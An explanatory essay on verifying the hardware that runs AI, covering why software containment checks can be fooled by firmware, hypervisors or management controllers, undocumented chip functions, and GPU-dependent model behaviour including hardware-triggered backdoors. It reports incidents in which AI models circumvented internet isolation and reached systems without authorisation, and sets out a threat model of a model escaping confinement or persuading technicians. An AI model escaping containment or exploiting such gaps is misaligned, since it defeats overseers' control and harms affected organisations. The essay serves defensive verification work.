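# Hardware attestation and verification of the computers that run AI

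## Why a software check depends on the machine beneath it

In hardware attestation, a computer's chips produce signed evidence of which chip is present, what code it has loaded and which settings are on. Someone elsewhere can check that evidence without relying on the operator's word. Hardware verification is broader and also includes records of who made and handled the components, physical inspection, and measurements taken from outside by separate instruments. The problem is older than today's AI. *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*, by Parno, McCune and Perrig, begins with an ordinary person who checks email or banks online and has to know something about the computer's state before trusting it with the job.

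An AI developer that tests how well a model can attack computers wants to be sure that the test machine cannot reach the internet. It usually runs a containment check, a test meant to confirm that an AI system can reach only what its developer allows. The check is normally a program, so it cannot observe the hardware directly and relies on what the layers beneath it return. If one of those layers returns false information, the check can pass on a machine that should fail.

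### The layers of an AI server

A server's central processing unit (CPU) runs general programs. Its graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units and does most of the computation for an AI model. According to *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposed design for confining dangerous models, GPUs do most of the work of inference, which is the computing of a model's outputs. CPUs distribute requests among the GPUs, move data in and out of GPU memory, and manage the model's access to outside services and to devices such as disks and network cards. A model's network access therefore depends largely on the CPU's side of the machine.

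The layer above the chips is firmware, low-level code that is stored on a device and starts and controls it. A server has many pieces of firmware. The main one, which people still call the BIOS, starts the processor and prepares the other devices. Network cards, disks and GPUs also have their own firmware. Many servers then run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which works like a complete computer for the software inside it. The operating system, such as Linux, runs directly on the hardware or inside a virtual machine, and provides programs with files, memory and network connections. The top layer is the model, a very large set of numbers with a program that computes with them, along with the tools its operator has connected to it, such as a command line or a web browser.

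Each layer of a computer gives the layer above it a simplified version of what lies below. A program that opens a file, for example, never handles the physical disk. Several layers of code therefore produce a machine's software inventory, the list of components and functions it reports to its programs, and this list can differ from what an engineer would find by opening the case.

The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. "Trusted" means that people depend on it, whether or not it deserves their trust. The base changes with the claim. For the claim that a certain program lists the machine's network ports correctly, the base includes the operating system, any hypervisor, the firmware and the chips, which comes to millions of lines of code. Engineers try to make the base smaller so that there is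 less to examine and there are fewer places for mistakes. *Flicker*, by McCune, Parno and colleagues, describes a system that runs a sensitive piece of code in isolation while depending on as few as 250 additional lines. The design by Mickens and colleagues has a much broader base, which includes a special hypervisor, custom chips, physical safeguards such as devices that disconnect network cables, and a detector for misbehaviour by the model. Its human administrators are only partly trusted and have to vote on important decisions.

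### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the input gives a quite different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone with the correct hash of a firmware file can therefore tell whether another copy is identical to the original, however large the file is.

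A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the message (in practice, the hash of the message). Anyone with the public key can then test the message and signature together, and the test succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. The test establishes which key signed the message, but not whether the message is true.

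A certificate is a statement, signed by another party such as a chip's manufacturer, that a public key belongs to a particular device. Another party may certify the manufacturer's key in turn, and the chain continues until it reaches a key that the person checking accepts without further proof.

In remote attestation, a chip hashes the firmware it is about to load, signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip, and sends the result through the operating system to a distant checker. The operating system cannot change the message without invalidating the signature.

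### A network port that drops off the list

Suppose a server has two network ports. The rules for a test allow port A, which leads only to a service the model needs, and forbid any other connection, but nobody has removed port B. A program checks the machine before the test begins and gets its answer in five steps.

1. At power-on, the firmware starts each device and makes it available to the rest of the machine.
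2. The hypervisor, if there is one, passes some devices on to the virtual machine and withholds others.
3. The operating system scans for devices, loads a driver (the code that operates one kind of device) for each one it finds, and builds a list.
4. The checking program requests the list of network devices from the operating system.
5. The program compares the list with the rules and prints "pass" or "fail".

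If the firmware leaves out port B at step 1, the operating system's scan at step 3 finds and records only one port. The answer becomes false at step 3, because the list matches the scan but omits a port the machine has. Steps 4 and 5 copy the error, even though neither the checking program nor the operating system has a bug. If the hypervisor had withheld the port instead, the omission would have entered at step 2, and the later steps would have produced the same result.

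A more careful program that read the system logs, repeated the scan, or tried to send data by every available route would do no better. The logs and the repeated scan also omit port B, and no test data leaves through it because the operating system has no driver for it. Suppose one machine has no port B, another has a hidden port B, and both return the same response to every request a program can make. Because a check bases its verdict on these responses, any check, however sophisticated, gives both machines the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.

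Server firmware can hide devices from the operating system, and this is an ordinary product feature. In one Dell server manual, hosted on ManualsLib, a setting called "Disabled (OS)" makes two built-in network ports unavailable to the operating system. According to the manual, the hardware may still be available to the embedded management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. *Embedded NIC*, a ManualsLib page from another server's manual, describes a setting that also hides the network controller from the operating system, but turns it off by holding the chip in reset. The operating system would not list the disabled ports on either machine, but those on the Dell server might still carry traffic.

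The same goes for other parts. Dell's firmware guide for its PowerEdge R650 server (2022) lists settings that control how many cores of each processor are enabled and that disable installed memory modules. An administrator can change these before the operating system starts, usually for routine reasons such as a faulty module.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, made the classic version of this point about programs in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He described altering a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code a processor runs. When the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a hidden password that would open any account. When it translated a clean copy of the compiler's source code, it put both alterations back in. Thompson could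 then remove every trace of them from the source code, so an inspector who read all the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong. The altered compiler would still add both alterations to every new compiler it built from that source code.

To do this, Thompson needed a supplier's access, because other people had to use the compiler he had installed as the official one. He argued that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a person who runs untrusted code, and he warned especially about code from companies "that employ people like me". The compiler was only an example. He could have used a lower-level program or even microcode, the firmware inside a processor that carries out its instructions. Thompson thought that such alterations are harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed one in microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

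Thompson credited the idea for the attack to an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. A note on an annotated copy of his lecture mentions a countermeasure that the annotator developed in a PhD dissertation. So there is some defense against the attack, though reading the source code does not provide it.

### The case for hardware evidence

Someone who runs a containment check reads a device list and trusts everything beneath it, just as Thompson's inspector read source code and trusted the compiler. The argument for checking the hardware instead has four premises.

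1. A software check reads the machine through the layers beneath it.
2. Whoever controls a lower layer controls what the check reads.
3. A model, an operator or a supplier may control such a layer, or somebody may have misconfigured it.
4. If a component beneath those layers signs a piece of evidence, the layers cannot alter it.

A check that must remain reliable even when a lower layer gives it false information therefore needs evidence from beneath that layer. Some of the premises behind this conclusion are much stronger than others.

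A software check that runs wholly inside a machine reads that machine through the layers beneath the check, so its result depends on them. Other tests collect their evidence outside the machine. For example, a tester can put a receiver on the far side of the network, have the machine send data, and see whether anything arrives. The receiver's record does not pass through the machine's lower layers. Similarly, a computer in a locked room with no cable is cut off by its physical setup, regardless of its software.

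**Whoever controls a lower layer controls what the check reads.** This is because lower layers implement what upper layers depend on, as *SubVirt*, a study by King, Chen and colleagues of malicious software that runs underneath an operating system, explains. For example, an operating system has complete control over a program's view of memory because every access goes through it. *SubVirt* traces the consequences in the history of rootkits, tools that intruders use to hide their activity. Early rootkits replaced ordinary programs, such as the one that lists running processes, and defenders caught them easily. Intruders then moved into the core of the operating system, and defenders followed. When both sides operate at the same level, neither has a built-in advantage, and the side that better anticipates the other wins. When one side moves to a lower level, it gains the advantage, whether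 it is the intruder or the defender. A security service that runs beneath malicious software should therefore be able to detect, contain and remove it, and hardware evidence is meant to secure this advantage.

Controlling the lower layer does not guarantee perfect concealment, though. King and colleagues write that software above a hidden layer would meet "little to no difference", depending on how completely that layer imitates the real machine, and they discuss ways to detect the imitation. The lower layer handles disk blocks and network packets, while the check examines files and connections, so falsifying files convincingly requires knowing how the operating system arranges them. A check may well expose a clumsy falsification, but it provides weak assurance because finding no trace can mean either that there is nothing to find or that the concealment is good. Leaving a port off a list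 is also among the easier falsifications, since manufacturers ship it as a menu option.

**Someone may control a lower layer or have set it up wrongly.** The evidence for this differs for each party that might do so.

| Adversary | What it can touch directly | What it can reach only by a further step |
|---|---|---|
| The model inside the machine | Its own outputs, the tools connected to it, and the software environment in which those tools run | The operating system, hypervisor or firmware, through a flaw or an open setting; the hardware, by persuading a technician |
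| The operator who holds the machine | The operating system, hypervisor, firmware settings, cables and the room itself | Secrets and circuits inside the chips, by physical attack |
| The supplier who made its parts | The circuits, the firmware as shipped, and the keys placed in the chip at manufacture | The machine in daily use, through a way in that the supplier left or through updates |

The operator needs little evidence, because whoever owns a server can open its firmware menu. A regulator or customer wants evidence so as not to depend on the operator's good faith, so it isn't enough for them that most operators have no reason to falsify anything. That reassurance is reasonable for a company checking its own machines.

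Thompson's compiler showed that a supplier could make a hidden alteration, but it gave no evidence of how often suppliers do so. A sceptic may reasonably say that the size of the risk is unknown.

The model is the newest of the three, and Mickens and colleagues design specifically against it. Their attacker is a trained and deployed model that might escape its confinement, accidentally or deliberately, and might study its surroundings to learn how or talk technicians into changing the hardware. Events since then provide some support for part of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*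 (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment gave them internet access.

These incidents support only the weaker claim that the software around a model can fail to contain it, whether or not the model tries to get out. As the companies describe them, neither incident depended on a false list of hardware, and neither proves that models rewrite firmware. Whether attestation would have caught them is a separate question. In the cases Anthropic described, the models did not need to break out of anything. The company also reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the test environment. A wrong setting is the least dramatic way for a lower layer to become false and,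 on this evidence, the best documented. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, which is sensible but leaves open what information the verification will rely on.

Upper layers cannot alter evidence signed beneath them. The mathematics of signatures supports this claim well, as does work on small trusted computing bases. The guarantees of McCune and colleagues hold even if the BIOS, the operating system and the devices with direct access to memory are all malicious, because the processor itself isolates the protected code and supports the evidence about it. "Beneath" here means closer to the secret inside the chip. Although the BIOS starts before the operating system, nobody has to trust either of them in this arrangement.

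A checker can rely on a device's signed report only under two demanding conditions. The attestation key, the private key with which the device signs its reports, must stay secret, because anyone who obtains a copy can put a valid signature on any report they like. The firmware that assembles the report must also be sound, because faulty or altered firmware can produce a genuine signature on a false statement. A dishonest layer between the device and the checker can also withhold a report, but the checker can treat a missing report as a failure.

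A valid signature shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but that chip may not be in the machine being inspected. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, Parno examined this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many ordinary computers. He found no standard way to establish trust in the TPM of a particular machine, and none of the solutions he considered fully satisfied him. This is a serious objection to relying on signatures alone to vouch for a specific server. The design by Mickens and colleagues requires remote attestation before anyone loads a model, and also has people periodically inspect the chips for tampering and look for added hardware.

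The most fundamental objection to signed evidence is that it only moves the problem of trust to a lower layer. *Turtles All The Way Down*, by McCune, Perrig and colleagues, opens with the old story of a woman who says the world rests on a giant tortoise, which stands on another, and so on all the way down. In a computer, the stack ends at the root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is trustworthy and that usually holds a secret fixed at manufacture. Relying on it helps against a model or an operator, because a checker no longer depends on millions of lines of code that either might change, only on a small component that neither can easily reach. It doesn't protect against the supplier, which made that component, and Thompson expected alterations at that level to be the hardest to find.

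## Hardware functions that a software inventory does not show

A machine's software inventory can miss more than a hidden network port. The capabilities a device reports to programs can differ from those its manufacturer has documented, and both can differ from what its circuits can physically do. Anyone can look up the first two, but there may be nobody, including the chip's designers, who knows everything the circuits can do.

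These differences occur even in ordinary products. VIA's C3 was a low-power processor that ran x86 instructions, as the Intel and AMD processors in most PCs do. Programs identify an x86 chip with the CPUID instruction, which returns the maker's name and a list of supported features. In the datasheet for one C3 model, VIA (2004) describes a setting that makes CPUID omit an instruction that "actually exists and operates correctly". A status entry always marks the chip's second-level cache, a store of fast memory, as disabled, even when the cache is on. VIA did this for compatibility. System software can also replace the maker's name with any twelve characters.

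A program that relied on these reports could be wrong on all three points, even though the datasheet gives the correct information. But the datasheet is also incomplete. VIA acknowledges that the chip has other registers (small stores that hold settings or data) for low-level testing, which it does not document. It warns only that accessing them has "unpredictable and disastrous results".

### Functions that software holds back

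Manufacturers sometimes sell a chip that can do more than they allow it to do. Nvidia did this openly in 2021 with the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. Cryptocurrency miners also wanted such cards, because mining consists largely of computing enormous numbers of hashes, which GPUs do quickly. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that Nvidia would limit the card's hash rate to make it less desirable to miners, and would sell them a separate product line. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the card's driver would detect the algorithm behind Ether, one of the main cryptocurrencies, and cut mining efficiency by roughly half. Other kinds of mining would run at full speed.

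After a journalist publicly doubted that Nvidia was telling the whole story about its limit on crypto mining, Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at the company, replied that the limit was "not just a driver thing". TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes him as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

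In March 2021, within weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that accidentally lacked the full limit. Notebookcheck gives the mining rate as 25 million hashes per second with the limit and between 45 and 50 million with the new driver. KitGuru reported that two hardware sites tried the driver and found that it worked without the special BIOS that early reports had said miners needed. Del Rizzo told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia withdrew it, though copies were already circulating, and a later driver restored the limit, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

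The card had contained the faster circuits from the start. Someone who measured its mining speed with the ordinary driver would have got 25 million hashes per second. That figure was correct for the card as Nvidia had configured it, but it was about half of what the chip could do. Measuring more carefully would not have revealed the difference, because the driver was limiting the speed.

Del Rizzo's claim about the handshake may still have been true in a narrow sense. If the card accepts only drivers that Nvidia has approved, an outsider cannot remove the limiter, but the card will also accept a driver that Nvidia approved by mistake. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* concludes that such protection is only as strong as its weakest link. Here the weakest link was Nvidia's control over its own releases. An operator could get the full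 speed by downloading the driver, without a laboratory or access to the chip's internals.

Nvidia later sold cards with what TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GPU-Z* calls "LHR silicon", short for "lite hashrate". TechPowerUp updated GPU-Z, its free diagnostic program, to label these cards. The label identifies the chip version but doesn't show whether Nvidia removed the circuits that made fast mining possible or only changed how the chip checks for permission to use them.

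The same uncertainty affects AI chips that manufacturers slow down to comply with export rules. Nvidia's A800, for example, was a version of its A100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. A manufacturer could impose such a limit by leaving out circuits, by blowing a fuse (a tiny connection inside the chip that cannot be restored), or by setting the limit in the firmware or the driver. Reading the specification sheet or timing the chip would not reveal which method was used, because the speed would be the same in each case.

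It matters to a regulator how a chip is limited, because an operator can install another driver but can't add a missing circuit. A limit in firmware falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the chip rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed and how well the manufacturer guards its signing key. Even a limit set by a blown fuse may be possible to bypass if the fuse only sets a value that firmware reads and acts on, because other firmware could ignore that value. To find out which kind of limit a chip has, a regulator needs the manufacturer's design documents or an independent examination of the chip. The mining limiter is a reason to ask how AI chips are limited, but it isn't evidence of how Nvidia or any other company limits a particular one.

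### Instructions and registers missing from the manual

In the mining case, the public at least knew that the function existed. In two other cases, security researchers found functions they had not been told about, and the documentation differs a good deal between the two.

In *GOD MODE unlocked*, presented at the Black Hat conference, the security researcher Christopher Domas (2018) reported that the VIA C3 processor had a second instruction set, which one control bit switched on. An ordinary program that used it could bypass the processor's protections for the memory and settings of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and take over the whole machine. On the model Domas mainly studied, someone with kernel privileges had to set the bit first, but on an older version he found it already set, so any program could use the second instruction set. He suggested that VIA lock the bit with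 a microcode update, or that operating systems clear it and check it periodically.

Domas called this a backdoor and said he had worked from patents because he couldn't find a developer manual. But VIA had documented the feature long before. In a datasheet for a related processor, VIA (2002) announced an "alternate instruction set" and stated that its privileged functions are available from any protection level. VIA repeated the passage in its 2004 datasheet, where it also described how a program enters the alternate mode and noted that all C3 processors have it.

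VIA disclosed that the instruction set existed and had alarming powers, but it did not disclose the instructions themselves, which it describes as "not documented for general usage". Customers with a good reason could ask their VIA representative for them. Critics therefore overstated the disclosure when they said the feature was fully documented, as reported in Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'*. Domas thought the feature was probably useful to the makers of embedded devices, and by 2018 the chip was old and no longer widely used. The case is weak evidence of a manufacturer's bad intent, but much better evidence that a competent person can look for existing documentation and fail to find it.

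Nobody has found comparable documentation for the Apple case. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of the security company Kaspersky, analyzed an attack on iPhones, including those of Kaspersky staff, that began with an invisible message. Recent iPhones have a hardware protection meant to keep the most sensitive parts of kernel memory safe even from an attacker who can write to the rest of it. The attackers gained that write access through other flaws. They then wrote to certain hardware registers, and the chip put their data into the protected memory.

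Apple's firmware includes a file called the device tree, which lists the address ranges of the hardware and is close to a literal software inventory. It did not list most of the registers used in the attack. Larin searched the device trees of different devices and firmware versions, the public source code, the kernel, the boot loader and the firmware of the smaller processors on the chip, and found no reference to the registers' addresses. He worked out that they belonged to a coprocessor that helps to run the GPU, partly because their addresses were next to its known ones, and partly because it crashed almost at once when he tried to access them. Five generations of iPhone chips and the M1 chip in Mac computers had the registers.

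The researchers first guessed that the feature was for debugging and that the short code the attackers had to supply with each piece of data was a makeshift lock. They corrected this in January 2024, after Hector Martin, an engineer known for his work on Apple hardware, recognized the code as an error-correcting code of the kind that protects stored data from random faults. The feature therefore probably gives direct access to the chip's cache. It is still unknown how the attackers learned of it. Larin and colleagues say the attackers could have found it by experiment, but also consider that someone may have disclosed it by accident.

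Kaspersky (2023) states that it informed Apple, which then mitigated the problem. Apple added the address ranges to a list that the operating system checks before it allows access to an address. An update cannot remove circuits from phones already in use. Software now restricts the undocumented function, as with the mining speed of the RTX 3060, and its safety depends on that software.

### Processors beside the main one

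Like the coprocessor in Apple's chip, many of the smaller processors in a computer run their own firmware. Of these, the baseboard management controller (BMC) usually matters most for a containment check. It is the embedded management controller that, according to the Dell manual, might still use a network port that the operating system can no longer detect.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, firmware and network connection, and generally runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the main processor is off. Administrators can use it to restart the server, change its firmware settings or see what would appear on its screen. The BMC often has a dedicated network socket, which does not appear in the operating system's list of network devices. A check that reads only that list could therefore miss a forbidden connection through the BMC.

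Manufacturers advertise the baseboard management controller (BMC) and describe it in its manual, and an inspector can often find its network socket on the back of the server. Because the BMC is documented and missing only from the software inventory, this gap is the easiest of these to close. An inspector can read the manual, then unplug the cable or record the traffic on it from outside the server.

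### Devices that misstate their identity

A device can also report the wrong name. Sellers of counterfeit graphics cards alter the BIOS of an old, slow card so that the computer recognizes it as a newer one. gHacks' *Latest GPU-Z detects some fake NVIDIA cards* gives the example of a buyer who pays for a GeForce GTX 1060 and receives a much weaker GTS 450, and says that such cards have turned up even in retail stores. KitGuru's *GPU-Z can now detect fake Nvidia-based graphics cards* links the large number of fakes to a graphics card shortage.

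Software caught these counterfeits because the sellers had changed the card's name but not the chip, which a program could still recognize. TechPowerUp explains in the release notes for GPU-Z 2.12 that the program puts "[FAKE]" before a card's name when the chip is not the one advertised on the box. The method covers only chips its developers know about, and at first it covered fourteen older Nvidia designs.

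GPU-Z can also flag genuine cards as fake. It flagged one owner's cards, but a TechPowerUp administrator investigated and concluded that they seemed genuine. Nvidia had apparently made that model with a different chip from the one GPU-Z expected. The cards had identified themselves correctly, and the check failed because people outside Nvidia had incomplete knowledge of the product.

Counterfeiters overstate what a card can do so they can charge more, whereas an operator hiding computing power from a regulator would want a powerful chip to pass for a weak one. The commercial cases show that an altered BIOS can make an ordinary computer accept a false name, at a cost low enough for petty fraud, but they are not evidence that anyone has disguised a powerful chip as a weak one. They also suggest that a more careful forger would have to falsify more than the name, since GPU-Z exposed the fakes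 by checking something the sellers had not altered.

### A radio that nobody designed

In all these cases, somebody put the function there on purpose, and a well-informed insider could have described it. A function can also arise without anyone intending it, as in a circuit-evolution experiment described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect transistors through programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm tried many wirings on the physical board, scored each, and bred new ones from the best. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. The algorithm had ten transistors and no capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing.

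Ten of twenty runs produced a working oscillator. Layzell had found that transistors almost never begin to oscillate by chance, so to get the process started he also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Some other circuits scored well on this reward without oscillating steadily. They picked up and amplified radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, using the copper tracks of the board as an aerial. The output voltage of many of the circuits rose when a person's hand came near.

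A complete and accurate inventory of this board would list transistors, switches and copper tracks, but no radio receiver. No part had an undocumented feature. Transistors are known to amplify signals and copper is known to pick up radio waves, and they formed a receiver because of how the algorithm had connected them. The PCs were also acting as radio transmitters, although nobody had designed them to do so.

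Knowing the design in detail was not enough to predict the board's behaviour. Bird and Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

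The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that a correct description of every part is enough to establish what the assembled machine can do. It does not show that an AI model could turn its server into a radio. The algorithm controlled the electrical connections directly and received a score for every attempt, while a model that runs as software on a server has nothing like this freedom. Layzell had also dropped the rules that engineers normally follow to make circuits behave predictably, and server manufacturers follow those rules. The evolved circuits only amplified whatever signals were in the air and did not exchange messages with anyone.

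### What probing with software can and cannot settle

Domas found the C3's entry instruction with software, which is reason for some optimism. He published his tools and ended his talk by telling the audience that backdoors exist "and we can find them". The way he narrowed the search is the best argument for systematic probing, but it also makes the limits of probing easy to see.

The processor had about 1,300 control registers. Domas timed how long each took to read, reasoning that registers with the same function take the same time, and cut the list to 43 distinct ones. At 64 bits each, that left 2,752 bits that might switch something on. He changed them one at a time, using a second computer to restart the machine whenever it crashed, and after about a week he knew which bits he could change without visible harm. He then changed all of those together and ran Sandsifter, a program that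 looks for instructions a processor accepts. It found one new instruction, the entrance to the alternate mode.

He put the number of possible x86 instructions at up to about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Sandsifter can finish in about a day only because it skips almost all the combinations.

The settings are a harder obstacle than the number of instructions. According to VIA's datasheet, when the control bit is off, a program that tries the entrance instruction gets an "invalid instruction" error, just as it would on a chip without the feature. Even a perfect scan of the C3 in its normal state would therefore have missed the function. Domas found it because he changed the settings first, which he did because patents had given him an idea of what to look for. With 2,752 bits there are 2²⁷⁵² possible settings, a number with more than 800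 digits, and he tested very few of them. His method would have missed a function that needed some bits changed and others left alone, or one that depended on a bit that crashed the machine.

A software scan can prove that a chip has an undocumented function by finding one working instruction that is missing from the manual, but it cannot prove that the chip has no hidden functions. A scan that finds nothing shows only that the instructions it tested did nothing unexpected under the settings it used. That result can also become outdated, because new microcode can change what an instruction does, and Google researchers found a flaw that let them load their own microcode into some AMD processors. A function deliberately hidden in a chip could be even harder to find if it responded only to one long, secret value.

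Longer scans and better tools reduce the risk, especially from accidents such as a forgotten test mode or a debugging feature left on. They help less against a function that needs several unlikely steps in the right order. The error-correcting code in the Apple case was only 20 bits long, so a computer could quickly try all of its roughly one million values. But someone probing the chip would also have had to know that the feature existed, where its registers were and in what order to write to them. Larin used a tool to record every access to most of the suspicious address range while macOS ran on an M1 Mac, and it recorded none. Kaspersky's researchers learned of the registers only because attackers had already used them.

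## Models that behave differently on different chips

An AI model can answer the same question differently on two types of GPU because of differences in rounding, even if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are identical and neither chip has a hidden function. A developer who tests a model on one type of GPU therefore can't assume that users will get exactly the same answers on another.

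### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so an addition often has to round its result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding 65504 and −65504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. If −65504 and 1 are added first, the exact sum is −65503, which the format cannot represent because its numbers are 32 apart at that size. The sum rounds back to −65504, and adding 65504 gives 0.

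A GPU spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result can be a sum of thousands of products. The chip divides the sum among many arithmetic units and then combines their partial sums. Nvidia's software picks a routine that suits each chip, and different routines group the terms differently. Nvidia's AI chips also have special circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores. Their exact rounding is undocumented and varies between generations.

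*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. The squares of its 10,000 entries add up to exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 computes the sum as 0.99999994, and the newer H100 computes it as 0.99999905.

Rounding errors this small rarely matter in a single sum, but they can visibly change the text a language model writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, it always takes the most probable one. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding errors can change which one ranks first. Each later token depends on those before it, so the rest of the answer may also differ.

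Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often the same model produces different text on different GPUs. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion weights at temperature zero on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. At the median position, the leading token was more than 50 times as probable as the runner-up. But at about one position in a hundred, it was at most 10 percent more probable, and a change of GPU typically shifted the ratio by about 6 percent. A long answer contains many of these near-ties, so changing the GPU can change the text.

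A model's text can differ between chips while its answers remain equally good. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues tested models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, which is the number of requests a machine processes together. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems, but only about 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems. These figures reflect changes in all three factors, not just the type of chip. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

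### Backdoors that depend on the chip

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is usually something in the input, such as a particular pattern in a picture. Möller and colleagues showed that it can instead be the hardware the model runs on. They altered the weights of image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, so that a chosen picture got one label on one GPU and a different label on another.

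The attacker must alter the weights before the victim deploys them, for example by uploading an altered model to a public website. The victim must also use more than one type of GPU. Someone who develops on one type and deploys on another could test the misclassified picture on the development machine and find nothing wrong.

The study covered five Nvidia configurations: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided into isolated slices, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. The researchers made 100 attempts for each pair of configurations on each of three vision models, using a new target picture and a fresh copy of the model each time. They report success rates above 94 percent for every pair except one, but their table gives 94 percent as the average for three of the chips on one model, so some pairs must have been a little lower. The altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance,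 so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to expose them.

The exception was the whole A100 paired with the divided one on ResNet. The two gave bit-for-bit identical results, so a backdoor had no difference to exploit. On the other two models, dividing the chip changed the arithmetic enough for the attack to work, even though the silicon was the same. A chip's name therefore doesn't fully describe how it will compute.

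An attacker can also target one configuration without changing the model's behaviour on the other four. This worked in more than 90 percent of attempts in most cases, but in only 64 to 69 percent for one of the models on three of the chips. The success rate fell as the researchers added target pictures to the same model. It stayed above 50 percent for up to four pictures, and they describe the attack as ineffective beyond that.

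They tried four defences on models that already had a backdoor:

| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Adding slight noise to every input | Most of them under moderate noise, but few under stronger noise |
| Changing the batch size | Close to 100, 50, 20 or 0 percent, depending on the case |
| Doing part of the arithmetic at lower precision | About 25, 20 and 10 percent for the three models |
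| One step of further training on clean data | About 6, 0.3 and 0 percent for the three models |

Möller and colleagues recommend actively changing the model, for example by training it further, rather than relying on incidental changes such as a new batch size. A developer who trains the model further should do so before the safety tests, because the training produces new, untested weights. Higher precision does not prevent the attack, which also worked with 32-bit numbers. It makes accidental differences rare, because few inputs lie extremely close to a tie, but an attacker can place the chosen input as close as necessary.

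Comparing hashes of the tested and deployed weights would not reveal the alteration, because both machines hold the same altered file. The developer would need a hash from a clean copy to compare against.

The experiments were narrow. All three models were image classifiers, each backdoor affected only the selected pictures, and an attacker had deliberately changed the weights. There seems to be no published demonstration of the same attack on a language model. The near-ties that Cooper and colleagues measured give some reason to think it is possible, but making a model do something harmful on only one chip would take much more than flipping one token.

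### Accidental changes in safety behaviour

When there is no attacker, the more practical worry is that a model might refuse a dangerous request during testing but comply with it in use. Kadadekar (2026) looked for this effect at different batch sizes in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. The study did not compare chips, but it is relevant because batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, much as the type of chip does.

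In a first test on three small models, 0.51 percent of safety results changed with the batch, according to automatic scoring. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. In a wider test of 15 models, rates ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent, and more results changed towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81). These rates are low and come from small models, and the 0.16 percent estimate depends on one person's judgement.

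Ordinary randomness has a larger effect than batch size. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that outcomes flipped between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 7.8 percent at temperature zero and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. The prompts and models differ from Kadadekar's, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tester with limited time would probably learn more from repeating each prompt than from trying another batch size.

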